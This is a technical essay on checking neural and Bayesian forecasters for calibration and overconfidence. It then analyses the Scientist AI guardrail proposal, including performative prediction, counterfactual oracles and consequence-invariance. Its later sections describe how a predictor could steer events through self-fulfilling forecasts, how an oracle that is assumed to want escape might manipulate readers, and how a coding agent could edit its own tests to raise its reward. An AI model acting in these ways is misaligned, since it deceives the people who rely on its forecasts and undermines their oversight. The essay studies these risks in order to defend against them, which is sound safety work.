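A guardrail's forecast can be wrong in two ways. The network may misstate the posterior, for example by omitting the cracked casing (T1) and reporting a 0.333 chance of a burst instead of 0.475. Or it may report the posterior accurately when the posterior predicts real pumps poorly, perhaps because the true fault is missing from the list. The two errors can cancel. If a third of such pumps burst, the 0.333 forecast will match the observed rate even though the network omitted T1. An assessor therefore has to compare the network's forecasts with the posterior and, separately, with what happens.

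### Ranking the truth among posterior samples

For most problems nobody can calculate the exact posterior to compare a network against. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, described a test that doesn't need it. Suppose the unknown quantity is the pressure at which a pipe bursts. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) then has four steps:

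1. Draw a bursting pressure from the prior.
2. Simulate a maintenance log for a pipe with that bursting pressure.
3. Give the log to the network and have it draw 99 pressures from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are lower than the pressure from step 1. This count, from 0 to 99, is the rank.

The assessor repeats this many times. If the network's posterior is exact, all 100 ranks are equally likely because, given the log, the true pressure and the network's 99 samples are all draws from the same posterior.

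A histogram of the ranks shows what kind of error the network makes. If its posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls below or above nearly all the samples, so the ranks pile up at both ends. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and biased ones produce a slope. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per bar, or 400 for a histogram of 20 bars. If the network's posteriors are bell curves with the right centre but half the right width, each end bar of that histogram will hold about 82 simulations instead of 20.

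One simulation is a weak test, because even a correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that even exact Bayesian inference is calibrated only on average over the prior. For example, 90% of simulated pumps with cracked casings burst on restart, but an engineer who sees only the log should still put the probability of a burst at 0.475.

A network can also pass a calibration test by ignoring the data. If 65% of the simulated pumps burst, a network that reports a 0.65 chance of bursting for every pump, without using its log, is perfectly calibrated. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a fix from earlier work, which ranks the true value against the network's samples by how well it explains the data as well as by its size. If the network ignores the log, its samples explain the log badly, so the true value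 ranks too high.

### Counting how often intervals hold the truth

A coverage test is simpler and uses the same simulations. For each log, the network gives the smallest range of pressures that contains 90% of its posterior probability, and the assessor counts how often the true pressure falls inside that range. The network is overconfident if this happens less than 90% of the time and conservative if it happens more often.

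Suppose a network's 90% intervals contain the true value in 70 of 100 simulations. If the network were calibrated, the expected count would be 90, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. The shortfall of 20 is more than six standard errors, so chance is an implausible explanation. A hundred simulations are too few to distinguish 90% coverage from 88%, but 5,000 are enough because they reduce the standard error to 0.4 percentage points.

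The result can depend on the scale used. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) gives the example of a bell curve whose 95% interval runs from −1.95 to 1.95. If the analyst works with the exponential of the same quantity, the smallest 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 5.23, and 5.23 corresponds to only 1.65 on the original scale. A posterior can therefore be conservative on one scale and overconfident on another. Forecasts of true-or-false statements, which are all the Predictor gives, don't have this problem. The assessor can check whether about 47.5% of the simulated pumps given a 0.475 probability of bursting do burst.

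### How overconfident neural posteriors are

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) ran coverage tests on seven methods and seven problems, including an epidemic, a queue, predator and prey populations, and a collision of two black holes. Two methods were amortized networks, three were neural methods that concentrate their simulations on a single observation, and two were older methods that keep the simulations that most resemble the data. Training budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. At each budget, they trained five networks for each amortized method and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations.

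Every method was overconfident in at least one setting. Small simulation budgets made the problem worse, but large ones did not always fix it. Overconfidence was especially marked in the methods that concentrate on one observation, even though they were designed for small budgets. Hermans and colleagues suggest this may be because later rounds don't simulate values that an early round wrongly ruled out, so the error reinforces itself. Averaging five independently trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a typical single network, though the average could still be overconfident.

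The study also found that testing an amortized method took about 200 days of processor time on average, compared with 2,800 days for non-amortized methods, which had to repeat the whole inference for each of 300 observations.

Scientist AI would mostly lose this advantage because its Predictor amortizes over questions about one fixed dataset. To run SBC, an assessor would have to simulate a world, generate its documents and train a new Predictor on them, then repeat the process for hundreds of other worlds. This is feasible for toy worlds and small networks, but even then it would test the training method rather than the Predictor that people intend to use.

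### Remedies since 2021

The simplest remedy is to relabel the intervals. If a network's 97% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, people can report them as 90% intervals. Conformal prediction refines this idea and guarantees coverage to within a known margin, even with a limited number of test cases. But it guarantees coverage only on average over observations. Delaunoy cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for each particular observation when observations are continuous.

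Other remedies change the training. Delaunoy and colleagues developed balancing, which adds a penalty that discourages overconfidence. They also tried Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible settings of the network's weights. With a specially designed prior, these were conservative or only slightly overconfident after as few as about ten simulations. However, they could need orders of magnitude more simulations than an ordinary network to concentrate as much probability on the truth.

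In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) train a network to do well on the worst dataset within a certain distance of its training dataset. In practice, they penalize the network if its loss changes sharply when a training example changes slightly. They compared four methods on four simulated problems. Ordinary training was overconfident on two problems, even with more simulations. Balancing was overconfident on two problems when simulations were scarce, and sometimes too cautious when they were plentiful. The new method was conservative or close to calibrated in every case except the predator and prey problem with 1,024 simulations, where it was slightly overconfident.

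On a cosmology problem with only 900 training simulations, ordinary training produced severely overconfident posteriors, and the new method came closest to the right coverage. But the test set had only 100 simulations, so a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance. On a graphics processor, training with the new method took about 1.25 times as long as ordinary training. Tuning the strength of the penalty added much more time, in one case raising the total from 93 seconds to 1,521.

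Other recent results are also mixed. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) describes a network that infers 16 properties of a pair of stars. The network passed SBC on 4,999 simulated systems and also passed coverage tests. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) describes a network that was calibrated on most tasks but clearly overconfident on one in which most of the data were noise. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (October 2026) refines the network's answer separately for each observation. When training simulations were scarce, this reduced severe overconfidence but didn't remove it.

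Overconfidence is therefore common but treatable, at least for problems with a few unknowns and a simulator that researchers can run at will. Developers of a guardrail should be willing to train it conservatively and accept intervals that are too wide and so somewhat less useful, because an interval that is too narrow can exclude the hazard.

### The cost of a lost theory

How much mode dropping matters depends on which theory the network loses. Suppose a theory has posterior probability w and predicts harm with probability h, and the full forecast is p. Without that theory, the forecast becomes

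(p − w × h) / (1 − w).

For T1 this is (0.475 − 0.25 × 0.9) / 0.75 = 0.333. Losing a theory lowers the forecast if that theory predicts a higher probability than the average, and raises it if the theory predicts a lower one.

Dropping an alarming theory can distort the forecast far more when that theory is improbable. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 1% and predicts certain disaster, while the others put the chance of disaster at 0.01%. The correct forecast is about 1%. If the network drops the alarming theory, its forecast is 0.01%, about a hundred times too low. Yet the reverse KL divergence, which variational training minimizes, rises by only 0.01 nats. Dropping T1 raised it by 0.29 nats, although the forecast fell by less than a third. A builder who monitors only this divergence would therefore mistake the more dangerous failure for the smaller one.

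Tests that average over all queries hide such failures too. Suppose one query in 10,000 concerns serious harm, and the network's 90% intervals miss the true value on every one of these queries. Overall coverage falls only from 90% to 89.991%. To detect that drop at two standard errors, an assessor would need about 44 million randomly chosen queries. Ten queries would be enough if the assessor tested only those about serious harm, because a calibrated network would miss all ten only once in ten billion such tests.

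Bengio and colleagues similarly require training to give "non-negligible weight to safety-relevant queries". If harm queries made up 10% of the training weight instead of 0.01%, the same errors on them would count a thousand times as much. This helps with the kinds of harm people have thought to ask about.

Statisticians also have tests that focus on the case at hand. *GenSBI* (2026), a software package, provides one alongside SBC and coverage tests, and recommends running them all. Säilynoja and colleagues adapt SBC by drawing possible truths from the network's posterior given the real data, simulating further data from each, and having the network infer the truth again from the real and simulated data together. As in ordinary SBC, the ranks should be uniform. In one example, with 50 groups of five measurements each, their version found a fault affecting a small region of the prior that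 ordinary SBC had missed.

The new version can miss a dropped theory. The network supplies the possible truths, so if it has dropped T1, none of the simulated pumps will have a cracked casing. If it omits T1 again when given the extra data, its answers are exactly those of a correct Bayesian whose prior gave T1 zero probability, and it passes. Säilynoja and colleagues think it very unlikely that biased inference would stay consistent in this way as data accumulate. That seems right for most numerical errors, but a network that always omits a theory is a plausible exception. An assessor needs to run ordinary SBC as well, which would easily catch this error because half of its simulated pumps have cracked casings.

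### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

All these tests take place inside a simulator, so a network can pass them and still fail on real data. In the paper on pairs of stars, the researchers expect errors on real systems to come mostly from differences between simulated and real observations. The Captcha reader described earlier had the same problem when first used on real images.

To test forecasts against the world, an assessor needs a scoring rule and questions whose answers the network has not seen. The rule should be proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. The logarithmic and Brier scores are proper, but the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not. If the true chance of a burst is 0.475, a forecast of q has an expected difference of 0.475 × (1 − q) + 0.525 × q, or 0.475 + 0.05q. This is lowest at q = 0, so a network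 trained on this rule would learn to report that the pump has zero chance of a burst.

Proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize errors about rare events. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 1% and the network estimates it at 0.01%, as it did after losing the alarming theory. Its expected Brier score is only about 1% worse than a perfect forecaster's, but its expected logarithmic loss is about 65% worse. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for a guardrail.

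Calibration error is easier to interpret. The assessor groups forecasts of similar size, compares each group's average forecast with how often the event happened, and averages the gaps. GPT-4's calibration error got worse when OpenAI post-trained it. The measure has the same weakness as coverage, because a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency gets a perfect result. Suppose half of all pumps have a 90% chance of bursting and the other half have a 10% chance. Forecasting 0.5 for every pump and forecasting each pump's actual chance are both perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09. An assessor should therefore report a proper score, such as the Brier score, next to the calibration error.

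Very small probabilities are hard to check by any of these methods. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in a million cases, an assessor needs about three million cases without a single occurrence, and no such record exists for a new technology. For many of the Predictor's latent statements, such as those about what somebody intended, nobody will ever observe the answer.

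### When every theory is wrong

If none of the theories is correct, more data can make Bayesian forecasts more confident without making them better. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 25% of the time and that it lands heads 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on the second theory by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 1,000 flips, a surplus of 30 heads or tails is normal, and it gives odds of about 2 × 10^14 to 1 in favour of one theory. The predictive probability of heads is then almost exactly 0.75 or 0.25, whereas before any flips, when the two theories had equal weight, it was the correct 0.5.

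*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) describes a similar failure in linear regression, one of the most common statistical models. Grünwald and van Ommen fitted lines and more complicated formulas to data, using a model that assumed equal noise at every point, although about half of the points had no noise. The correct formula was among the candidates and there were no outliers, but as the sample grew, the posterior shifted to increasingly complex formulas that predicted worse. As with the coin, this happened because a mixture of bad theories could score better than any single theory available.

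Their remedy is to raise every likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less, and to choose the power whose forecasts best predict the next data points. With a power of 0.1, the odds in the coin example would be 27 to 1. The forecast would still be poor but less extreme, and a few more flips the other way could correct it.

Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the Predictor's theories is correct, but a finite network will average over approximations, so the problem in the coin example could arise here too. Researchers can check for it by simulating new data from the posterior and comparing them with the real data, which is called a posterior predictive check. In the coin example, a thousand simulated flips would include about 750 heads and look very different from the real flips. These checks cannot reveal failures in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Amortization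 adds another risk, because real data that no theory can produce may be unlike anything the network was trained on. Delaunoy cites work in which tiny changes to an observation drastically altered the network's posterior.

### Cold posteriors

Another line of research uses Bayesian neural networks, in which each setting of the weights is a theory and the forecast is an average over settings, weighted by their posterior probability. These networks are useful for testing whether more exact Bayesian inference gives better forecasts.

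In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) used careful MCMC sampling on networks that classified images and film reviews. They reported that the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network with ordinary training. Predictions improved when they made the posterior "cold" by raising it to a power above 1, which concentrates probability on the settings that were already most probable. Halving the entropy bonus in GFlowNet training concentrates probability in the same way, and in the pump example it would let the restart go ahead.

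This is the opposite of Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, which makes the data count for less. The remedies probably differ because a wrong model can either overstate or understate the strength of evidence. Aitchison (2021), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, pointed out that image collections often include only pictures whose labels several people agree on. If three people independently chose the same label, the correct likelihood is the cube of the likelihood for a single label, but a standard model counts the evidence only once. Cooling the posterior partly corrects for this.

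In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran a much more exact version of the experiment, using hundreds of specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very accurate MCMC method, on full-size networks. They found little sign of a cold posterior effect and traced most of the earlier result to data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). On test images similar to the training images, their Bayesian networks outperformed both ordinarily trained networks and ensembles.

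The effect still matters in practice. Delaunoy used a related adjustment that weakens the influence of the prior. At full strength, the prior kept the Bayesian networks cautious but inaccurate. Reducing it to a hundredth of its strength made them more accurate but somewhat less cautious. Delaunoy advises strengthening the prior if tests show overconfidence and weakening it if predictions are poor. This is sensible engineering, but the forecasts then depend partly on test results, and a test set with no rare hazards could lead a builder to weaken the prior until the networks are not cautious enough.

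### Bayesian networks on unfamiliar inputs

More troublingly, Izmailov and colleagues found that the near-exact Bayesian networks did worse than ordinary ones on images corrupted with noise or blur. This was surprising because people often recommend Bayesian averaging for unfamiliar inputs.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explained the result later the same year in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). Suppose one of the pump's sensors read exactly zero in every training log. The weight that the network gives to this sensor then has no effect on how well it fits the data, so the posterior for the weight is the same as the prior, and each network in the average has a different random weight there. If the sensor starts to give readings, these random weights make the forecast worse. Ordinary training usually includes a small penalty on large weights, which pulls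 the unused weight to zero, so the network ignores the sensor. The same problem arises in Bayesian averaging with any combination of inputs that never varies in training. A prior that favours small weights for such combinations made the Bayesian networks more robust to many kinds of corruption.

In this experiment the inference was nearly perfect, and the failure came from the prior. Under a prior over random weights, an unused sensor is probably important, whereas Bengio's prior over causal models favours short descriptions and would usually leave the sensor out. The failure therefore does not necessarily carry over to Scientist AI's target, but it does undercut any claim that Bayesian averaging is safer on unfamiliar inputs whatever the prior. If the prior is over network weights, the full method may also add very little to an ensemble of ordinary networks, which takes less compute and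 already reduces overconfidence. The case for Scientist AI's approach depends on its prior over explanations being better than a prior over weights, and on the network following that prior when the inputs are unfamiliar.

### Epistemic caution

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues states the accuracy that a guardrail most needs as a property called epistemic caution. Let Q be the Predictor's answer to a query, P the posterior's answer, and ρ a small number. The Predictor fails on the query if

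Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ, or Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a probability of harm below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%. It is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of deployment queries on which it fails this way goes to zero as training continues.

This property concerns only confident errors. When the pump's network loses T1 and outputs 0.333 instead of 0.475, it passes at every small ρ, even though the restart goes ahead. The network that outputs 0.01% instead of 1%, a hundredfold error, fails if the assessor chooses a small enough ρ, such as 0.005, but passes at ρ = 0.1.

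The paper proves that the Predictor will be epistemically cautious. On any query where the Predictor fails, Q and P differ by more than ρ/2. The paper assumes that, with training, the share of deployment queries on which Q and P differ by more than some amount δ goes to zero, and that δ also shrinks to zero. Once δ is below ρ/2, all the failures are among those queries, so the failures become increasingly rare too.

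The argument is valid, but it assumes the part that is hard to show, which is that training produces a network close to the posterior on almost every deployment query. Given that assumption, it follows easily that the network will make few large errors on those queries. As with prior-fitted networks, knowing that the exact posterior minimizes the objective does not tell us how close a real network gets to it. Deployment queries may also differ from the training queries. People will presumably consult an advanced predictor about new materials, new organisms and new machines, where errors are most likely.

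Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still give overconfident answers to some rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach new conditions. The comparison is fair, but the rare queries may be the ones that matter. If one query in 10,000 is about harm, the Predictor can get all of those wrong with an overall failure rate of only 0.01%. A scaffold that searches through thousands of plans for one with a low forecast of harm would also tend to find plans whose harm the Predictor underestimates.

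The paper's practical answer is a safety margin. If the Predictor is within δ of the posterior, a scaffold can allow an action only when the forecast is more than δ below the limit. For the pump, a margin of 0.07 would be enough to block the restart after the network lost T1, since 0.333 + 0.07 is above 0.40, but a margin of 0.05 would not. To choose the margin well, a builder has to know how large the Predictor's errors are, but nobody can calculate the posterior for real questions. The best estimate would come from small artificial worlds that have exact answers and include hazards the training records barely mention. The margin for a Predictor trained on the real world would need to be at least as large as the error measured there, because the real world involves larger theories and less familiar questions.

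## Keeping the effects of predictions out of training

A scoring rule such as log loss rewards honest forecasts only if the forecast cannot change the event. Once people act on its forecasts, a predictor can also improve its score by making events easier to predict. LawZero gives the example of a Brazil player in the World Cup who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A Predictor doesn't play in the game, but publishing its forecast may be enough to affect the result.

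### How a forecast can steer

Suppose a predictor publishes a probability q that a bank will fail this month, and depositors withdraw more money when q is higher. Let the bank's actual chance of failing be 0.1 + 0.8q. The table gives the expected Brier score for three forecasts (lower is better).

| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
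| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Only the forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, but it gets the worst score of any forecast from 0 to 1. If training rewarded accuracy measured after publication, the system would learn to publish 0 or 1, which would probably save the bank or ruin it. Those two forecasts score equally, so which one the system learns to publish could depend on an accident of training.

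*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences its own target. In the paper's example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges them a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a model's predictions are performative whenever they are about people.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for such a predictor. A performatively stable predictor is the best one for the data that its own use produces. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest error once its influence on the data is included. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6 plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The stable forecast is 0.633, which is also the actual chance of heads after its release. The optimal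 forecast is 0.70, although the chance of heads is then only 0.65. Exaggeration lowers the expected error because it makes the coin more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable predictors can be arbitrarily worse than optimal ones by this measure, and that a search for a stable predictor can end at the predictor with the highest error, as in the bank example.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

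An older proposal removes the incentive by scoring a system only on answers that nobody sees. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. As a worst case, it assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and has the goal of escaping. Occasionally, at random, the proposed system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic scorer then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

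The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this in terms of cause and effect. The outcome affects the reward only when nobody has read the answer, and an unread answer cannot affect the outcome, so the oracle cannot increase its reward by manipulating readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. The network's error went to zero when its forecasts stayed hidden, but not when people could read them. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, a forecast of 6 is correct if it stays hidden, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A published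 forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, because the profit would also have been 10.5.

This kind of error is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that turn out wrong because someone acts on them. A counterfactual oracle describes the disaster that would happen if nobody heard the forecast.

The method has practical limits. A prediction about whether a medical treatment works can be scored only if someone tests the treatment while the prediction is hidden. A comment on the blog post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes another problem, which arises when several groups each run their own oracle and hide its answers at different times. Each oracle then learns from outcomes influenced by the others' published answers, so together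 they may learn to make manipulative predictions.

### A fixed record of the past

Bengio and colleagues want to avoid rewarding the Predictor for anything that happens after it releases an answer. They fix the dataset before a training run and do not add the consequences of that Predictor's answers to it during the run. The objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice among checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) must not favour a Predictor for the effects of deploying it. This restriction covers actual, predicted and desired effects, so developers could not ask the Predictor which of two checkpoints would do more good and keep that one.

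The design treats a released answer as an intervention, an action that sets a variable from outside, so that the Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. If someone learns that the Predictor gave the pump a 0.9 chance of bursting, that is evidence that the log looked bad, and therefore that the casing is cracked. If someone instead sets the released answer to 0.9, this affects what the engineer does next but is not evidence about the casing. Setting the answer this way is written do(answer = 0.9) in the standard notation for causal models, and it is allowed to change only the Predictor's beliefs about the future.

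The authors suggest teaching this distinction with practice questions generated from small causal models. They would also set up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and add the results to the dataset.

They propose splitting the objective into one part that scores how well the Predictor explains the records and another that scores its forecasts while holding those explanations fixed. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss on forecasts by changing the explanations, for example by making the Predictor surer about the casing than the log justifies. They say the split is enough to remove explicit rewards for consequences, but they have not shown that it meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

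### Relabeling the future

The formal definition uses symmetry. Every possible world has a prior probability. A relabeling, written σ, matches each world with another so that the past stays the same and every event keeps its prior probability. For example, if someone will flip a fair coin tomorrow, σ might exchange heads and tails along with everything that follows from them.

A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if every such relabeling leaves its answers unchanged:

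Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In the coin example, it must give heads and tails the same probability. An objective is consequence-invariant if it gives a Predictor and its relabeled version the same loss. A training process is consequence-invariant if relabeling the Predictor before and after an update doesn't change the probability of that update.

The exact posterior passes this test. It equals the prior probability of x, y and the data together, divided by the prior probability of x and the data. A relabeling changes neither probability, because the data are in the past and the relabeling preserves the prior.

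An objective that rewards a preferred outcome is not invariant to swapping the outcomes. Suppose two Predictors fit the data equally well, but the objective favours the first because its release makes heads more likely. Swapping heads and tails makes the objective favour the second. An invariant objective would give each Predictor the same loss before and after the swap, so their order could not reverse.

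A network that answers 0.5 to every question is also invariant, so invariance does not imply accuracy. A newly initialized network will almost certainly not be invariant, because its random errors are not symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not the network at every stage of training. They acknowledge that outsiders would find this requirement hard to check from a system's behaviour.

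### Steering a random walk

The paper's main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The chance of a step right equals the Predictor's released forecast of a step right, but never goes below 1/4 or above 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore self-fulfilling. The printed formula has its inequality reversed, which contradicts the paper's account of the example.

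This gives the Predictor a lot of control over the marker. To bring the marker to +5, it can forecast 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. Every forecast is perfectly calibrated, so no test of calibration could detect the steering.

Invariance does rule it out. Consider the relabeling that exchanges left and right by flipping every random bit and every bit of the released forecasts. It preserves the prior, because the example treats all forecasts as equally likely in advance. An invariant Predictor must therefore satisfy

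Q(right, at position z) = 1 − Q(right, at position −z).

If the Predictor forecasts 3/4 at +3, it must forecast 1/4 at −3. It therefore cannot steer to +5, which requires forecasting 3/4 at both positions. At 0 it must forecast exactly 1/2, so it cannot favour either direction from there.

However, the Predictor can still steer the marker to 0, because forecasting 3/4 on the left and 1/4 on the right satisfies the equation. It can also drive the marker away from 0 on both sides. This symmetry also permits a reward for accuracy measured after release, because exchanging left and right leaves the reward unchanged. Under such a reward, forecasts of 1/4 or 3/4 would do better than a forecast of 1/2, with an expected Brier score of 0.19 rather than 0.25 (lower is better). In this example, the explicit ban on using the effects of deployment has to exclude that reward.

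In a second example, the protection covers every position. The marker moves around a circle, and after deployment a random shift makes all starting positions equally likely. A relabeling can now map any position to any other, so an invariant Predictor cannot steer the marker towards a particular one.

The protection therefore depends on how many equally probable alternatives an outcome has. Bengio and colleagues expect it to apply wherever the world has a symmetry that language can describe, but they do not analyse how often that happens. Many real harms seem to lack such a symmetry. For example, operators losing the ability to shut a system down has no obvious counterpart with the same prior probability. Relabelings alone are unlikely to prevent much steering toward such harms, so the ban on explicit rewards is probably the more important requirement in practice.

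### Who chooses a self-fulfilling forecast

The posterior is uniquely defined even when forecasts influence events, because it depends only on the prior and the fixed data. The difficulty comes when the scaffold decides what to release. Bengio and colleagues ask for a forecast q that is still the Predictor's answer after taking its own release into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q)).

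The only solution for the bank is 0.5. But suppose depositors ignore any forecast below 0.5, leaving a 0.05 chance of failure, and rush to withdraw at 0.5 or above, raising that chance to 0.95. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 are then both self-fulfilling. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls a predictor stable if the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. Either forecast would look accurate in the data, even though a forecast of 0.95 makes the bank very likely to fail.

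In the proposed design, the scaffold makes this choice using explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, it might release 0.05 because that forecast has the lower predicted probability of harm. Choosing between forecasts this way steers events, so the people who write the criteria have real power over what happens. The choice also still depends on the Predictor estimating harm accurately.

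Sometimes no forecast matches the probability that results from releasing it. Suppose someone asks whether the waterworks pipe will burst today, and the engineer will restart the pump only if the forecast is 0.40 or less. A forecast in that range leads to a restart, which gives a 0.475 chance of a burst. But a forecast of 0.475 prevents the restart and so makes a burst very unlikely. One proposal is to release the forecast that comes closest to the resulting probability. Here that forecast is 0.40, which is off by only 0.075 but lets the restart go ahead.

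The guardrail might block this answer. A more reliable solution is to ask for the chance of a burst if the engineer restarts the pump. The answer is 0.475 whether or not the restart happens, because the question specifies the action. For decisions about safety, a scaffold should generally ask about the consequences of each possible action rather than what will happen overall.

### Does training the Explainer create an agent?

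GFlowNet training is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning, so an Explainer trained this way would have a policy and a reward. This matters only if an output can affect its own reward by changing the world. A theory's reward depends only on the prior and on records that already exist, so nothing people do after reading about T2 can raise its weight. In contrast, the reward of a chatbot trained for approval depends on how its answer affects the rater.

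This difference affects what training encourages, but it does not separate Scientist AI from all reinforcement learning. A language model rewarded for solving mathematics problems with fixed answers cannot change those answers either. A coding agent that can edit its own tests, however, can raise its reward by changing its environment. Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out rewards that create preferences about future states of the world, rather than all reinforcement learning.

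The boundary is harder to maintain partly because the Predictor helps score the Explainer's proposals while it is still learning. The Explainer could earn rewards by finding statements that the Predictor misjudges, much as language models found probabilistic programs that inflated their own likelihoods. According to the proposal, an argument that doesn't support its conclusion will produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes. This penalty should catch many bad explanations, but not errors that the Predictor makes consistently.

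Second, under the proposal, the system may use tools such as databases and simulators only if doing so reduces error on the current query and does not train the Predictor to steer the world. Any learned component that chooses tools must be judged by improvement in the training objective. Even so, if a tool call can alter a database, training might reward alterations that make later queries easier. Training on recorded tool results, or resetting the tools after every call, would prevent this. Live experiments are harder to handle because the world cannot be reset after each one.

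Writing a long explanation also requires choosing early steps for the sake of later ones, and a network could apply that skill elsewhere. Even if training doesn't reward applying it elsewhere, it might accidentally produce a network that does.

### Feedback from one training run to the next

A dataset is fixed only for one training run. Bengio and colleagues allow later runs to use a larger dataset that includes the observed consequences of earlier answers, recorded like any other observations. A Predictor's answers can therefore influence its successor's training data, though not its own.

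Retraining does not by itself reward steering. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a predictor that developers repeatedly refit to the data produced by its previous version. If those data respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the loss function is well behaved, the process converges on a stable predictor. In the first bank example, an initial forecast of 0.1 leads to failure 18% of the time. Retraining then gives forecasts of 0.18 and 0.244, and the sequence approaches 0.5 rather than the extreme forecasts that would score best.

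With a stronger response, retraining can still push events to an extreme. Suppose the bank's chance of failure is 1.2q − 0.1, limited to between 0 and 1. The forecast of 0.5 is still stable, but forecasts that start at 0.45 fall to 0.44, then 0.428, and eventually 0, while forecasts that start at 0.55 rise to 1. A small initial error therefore determines whether the bank fails, even though no system in this process has a goal.

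Scientist AI has some defence against this, because its records can include the released forecasts as well as the outcomes. A later Predictor could then learn that forecasts cause withdrawals, instead of concluding that the bank itself has changed. But this requires enough variation in the past forecasts. If they were all close to 0.45, the Predictor could learn little from them about how depositors would react to a forecast of 0.1.

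Choosing between designs is more worrying. Suppose developers release one system that forecasts 0.5 for banks like the first one and another that forecasts 1. After a year, the second system has the better Brier score, 0.10 compared with 0.25. If the developers keep the more accurate system, they keep the one whose forecasts ruin banks, even though training rewarded neither system for ruining them.

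A comment on the counterfactual oracle post describes an extreme version of this process, in which an algorithm leaves a network unchanged whenever the network succeeds at a task and randomizes it whenever it fails. Each decision depends only on the current task, but the networks that last are those whose behaviour also leads to success in later tasks. The commenter later agreed that the argument does not apply to gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, but thought it still applied to evolutionary algorithms. Developers who keep successful designs and discard the rest are running something like an evolutionary algorithm.

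Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment, and say that deployment results should not shape the selection of future Predictors. Taken literally, the second rule would mean that a company could not use a design's success with customers as a reason to keep it. Few companies would accept such a rule, and even if they did, customers would still choose between products.

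This kind of selection is much weaker than gradient descent. If developers pick one of eight independently trained systems, and each has a trait with probability p, the chosen one has it with probability at most 8p. But if each generation inherits the trait, ten such rounds could in principle make it up to about a billion times as common.

Developers can reduce the problem by comparing designs on past events that the systems' forecasts could not have affected. For current events, they could borrow an idea from Armstrong and O'Rourke, withholding a random sample of forecasts and scoring the designs only on that sample. In the bank example, if depositors who see no forecast behave as they would after a forecast of 0, banks in the sample fail 10% of the time. The system that always forecasts 1 then has a Brier score of 0.90, and the one that forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25. People can't benefit from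 forecasts they don't see, so developers would need to avoid withholding urgent warnings.

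## Estimating how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Even if no part of training rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, training could produce a dangerous one by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of this in Theorem 5.26 of their 2026 paper. The bound is the share of dangerous Predictors among random networks of similar accuracy, multiplied by the factor by which training increases that share. The proof is short and correct, but nobody has measured either number.

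### What counts as dangerous

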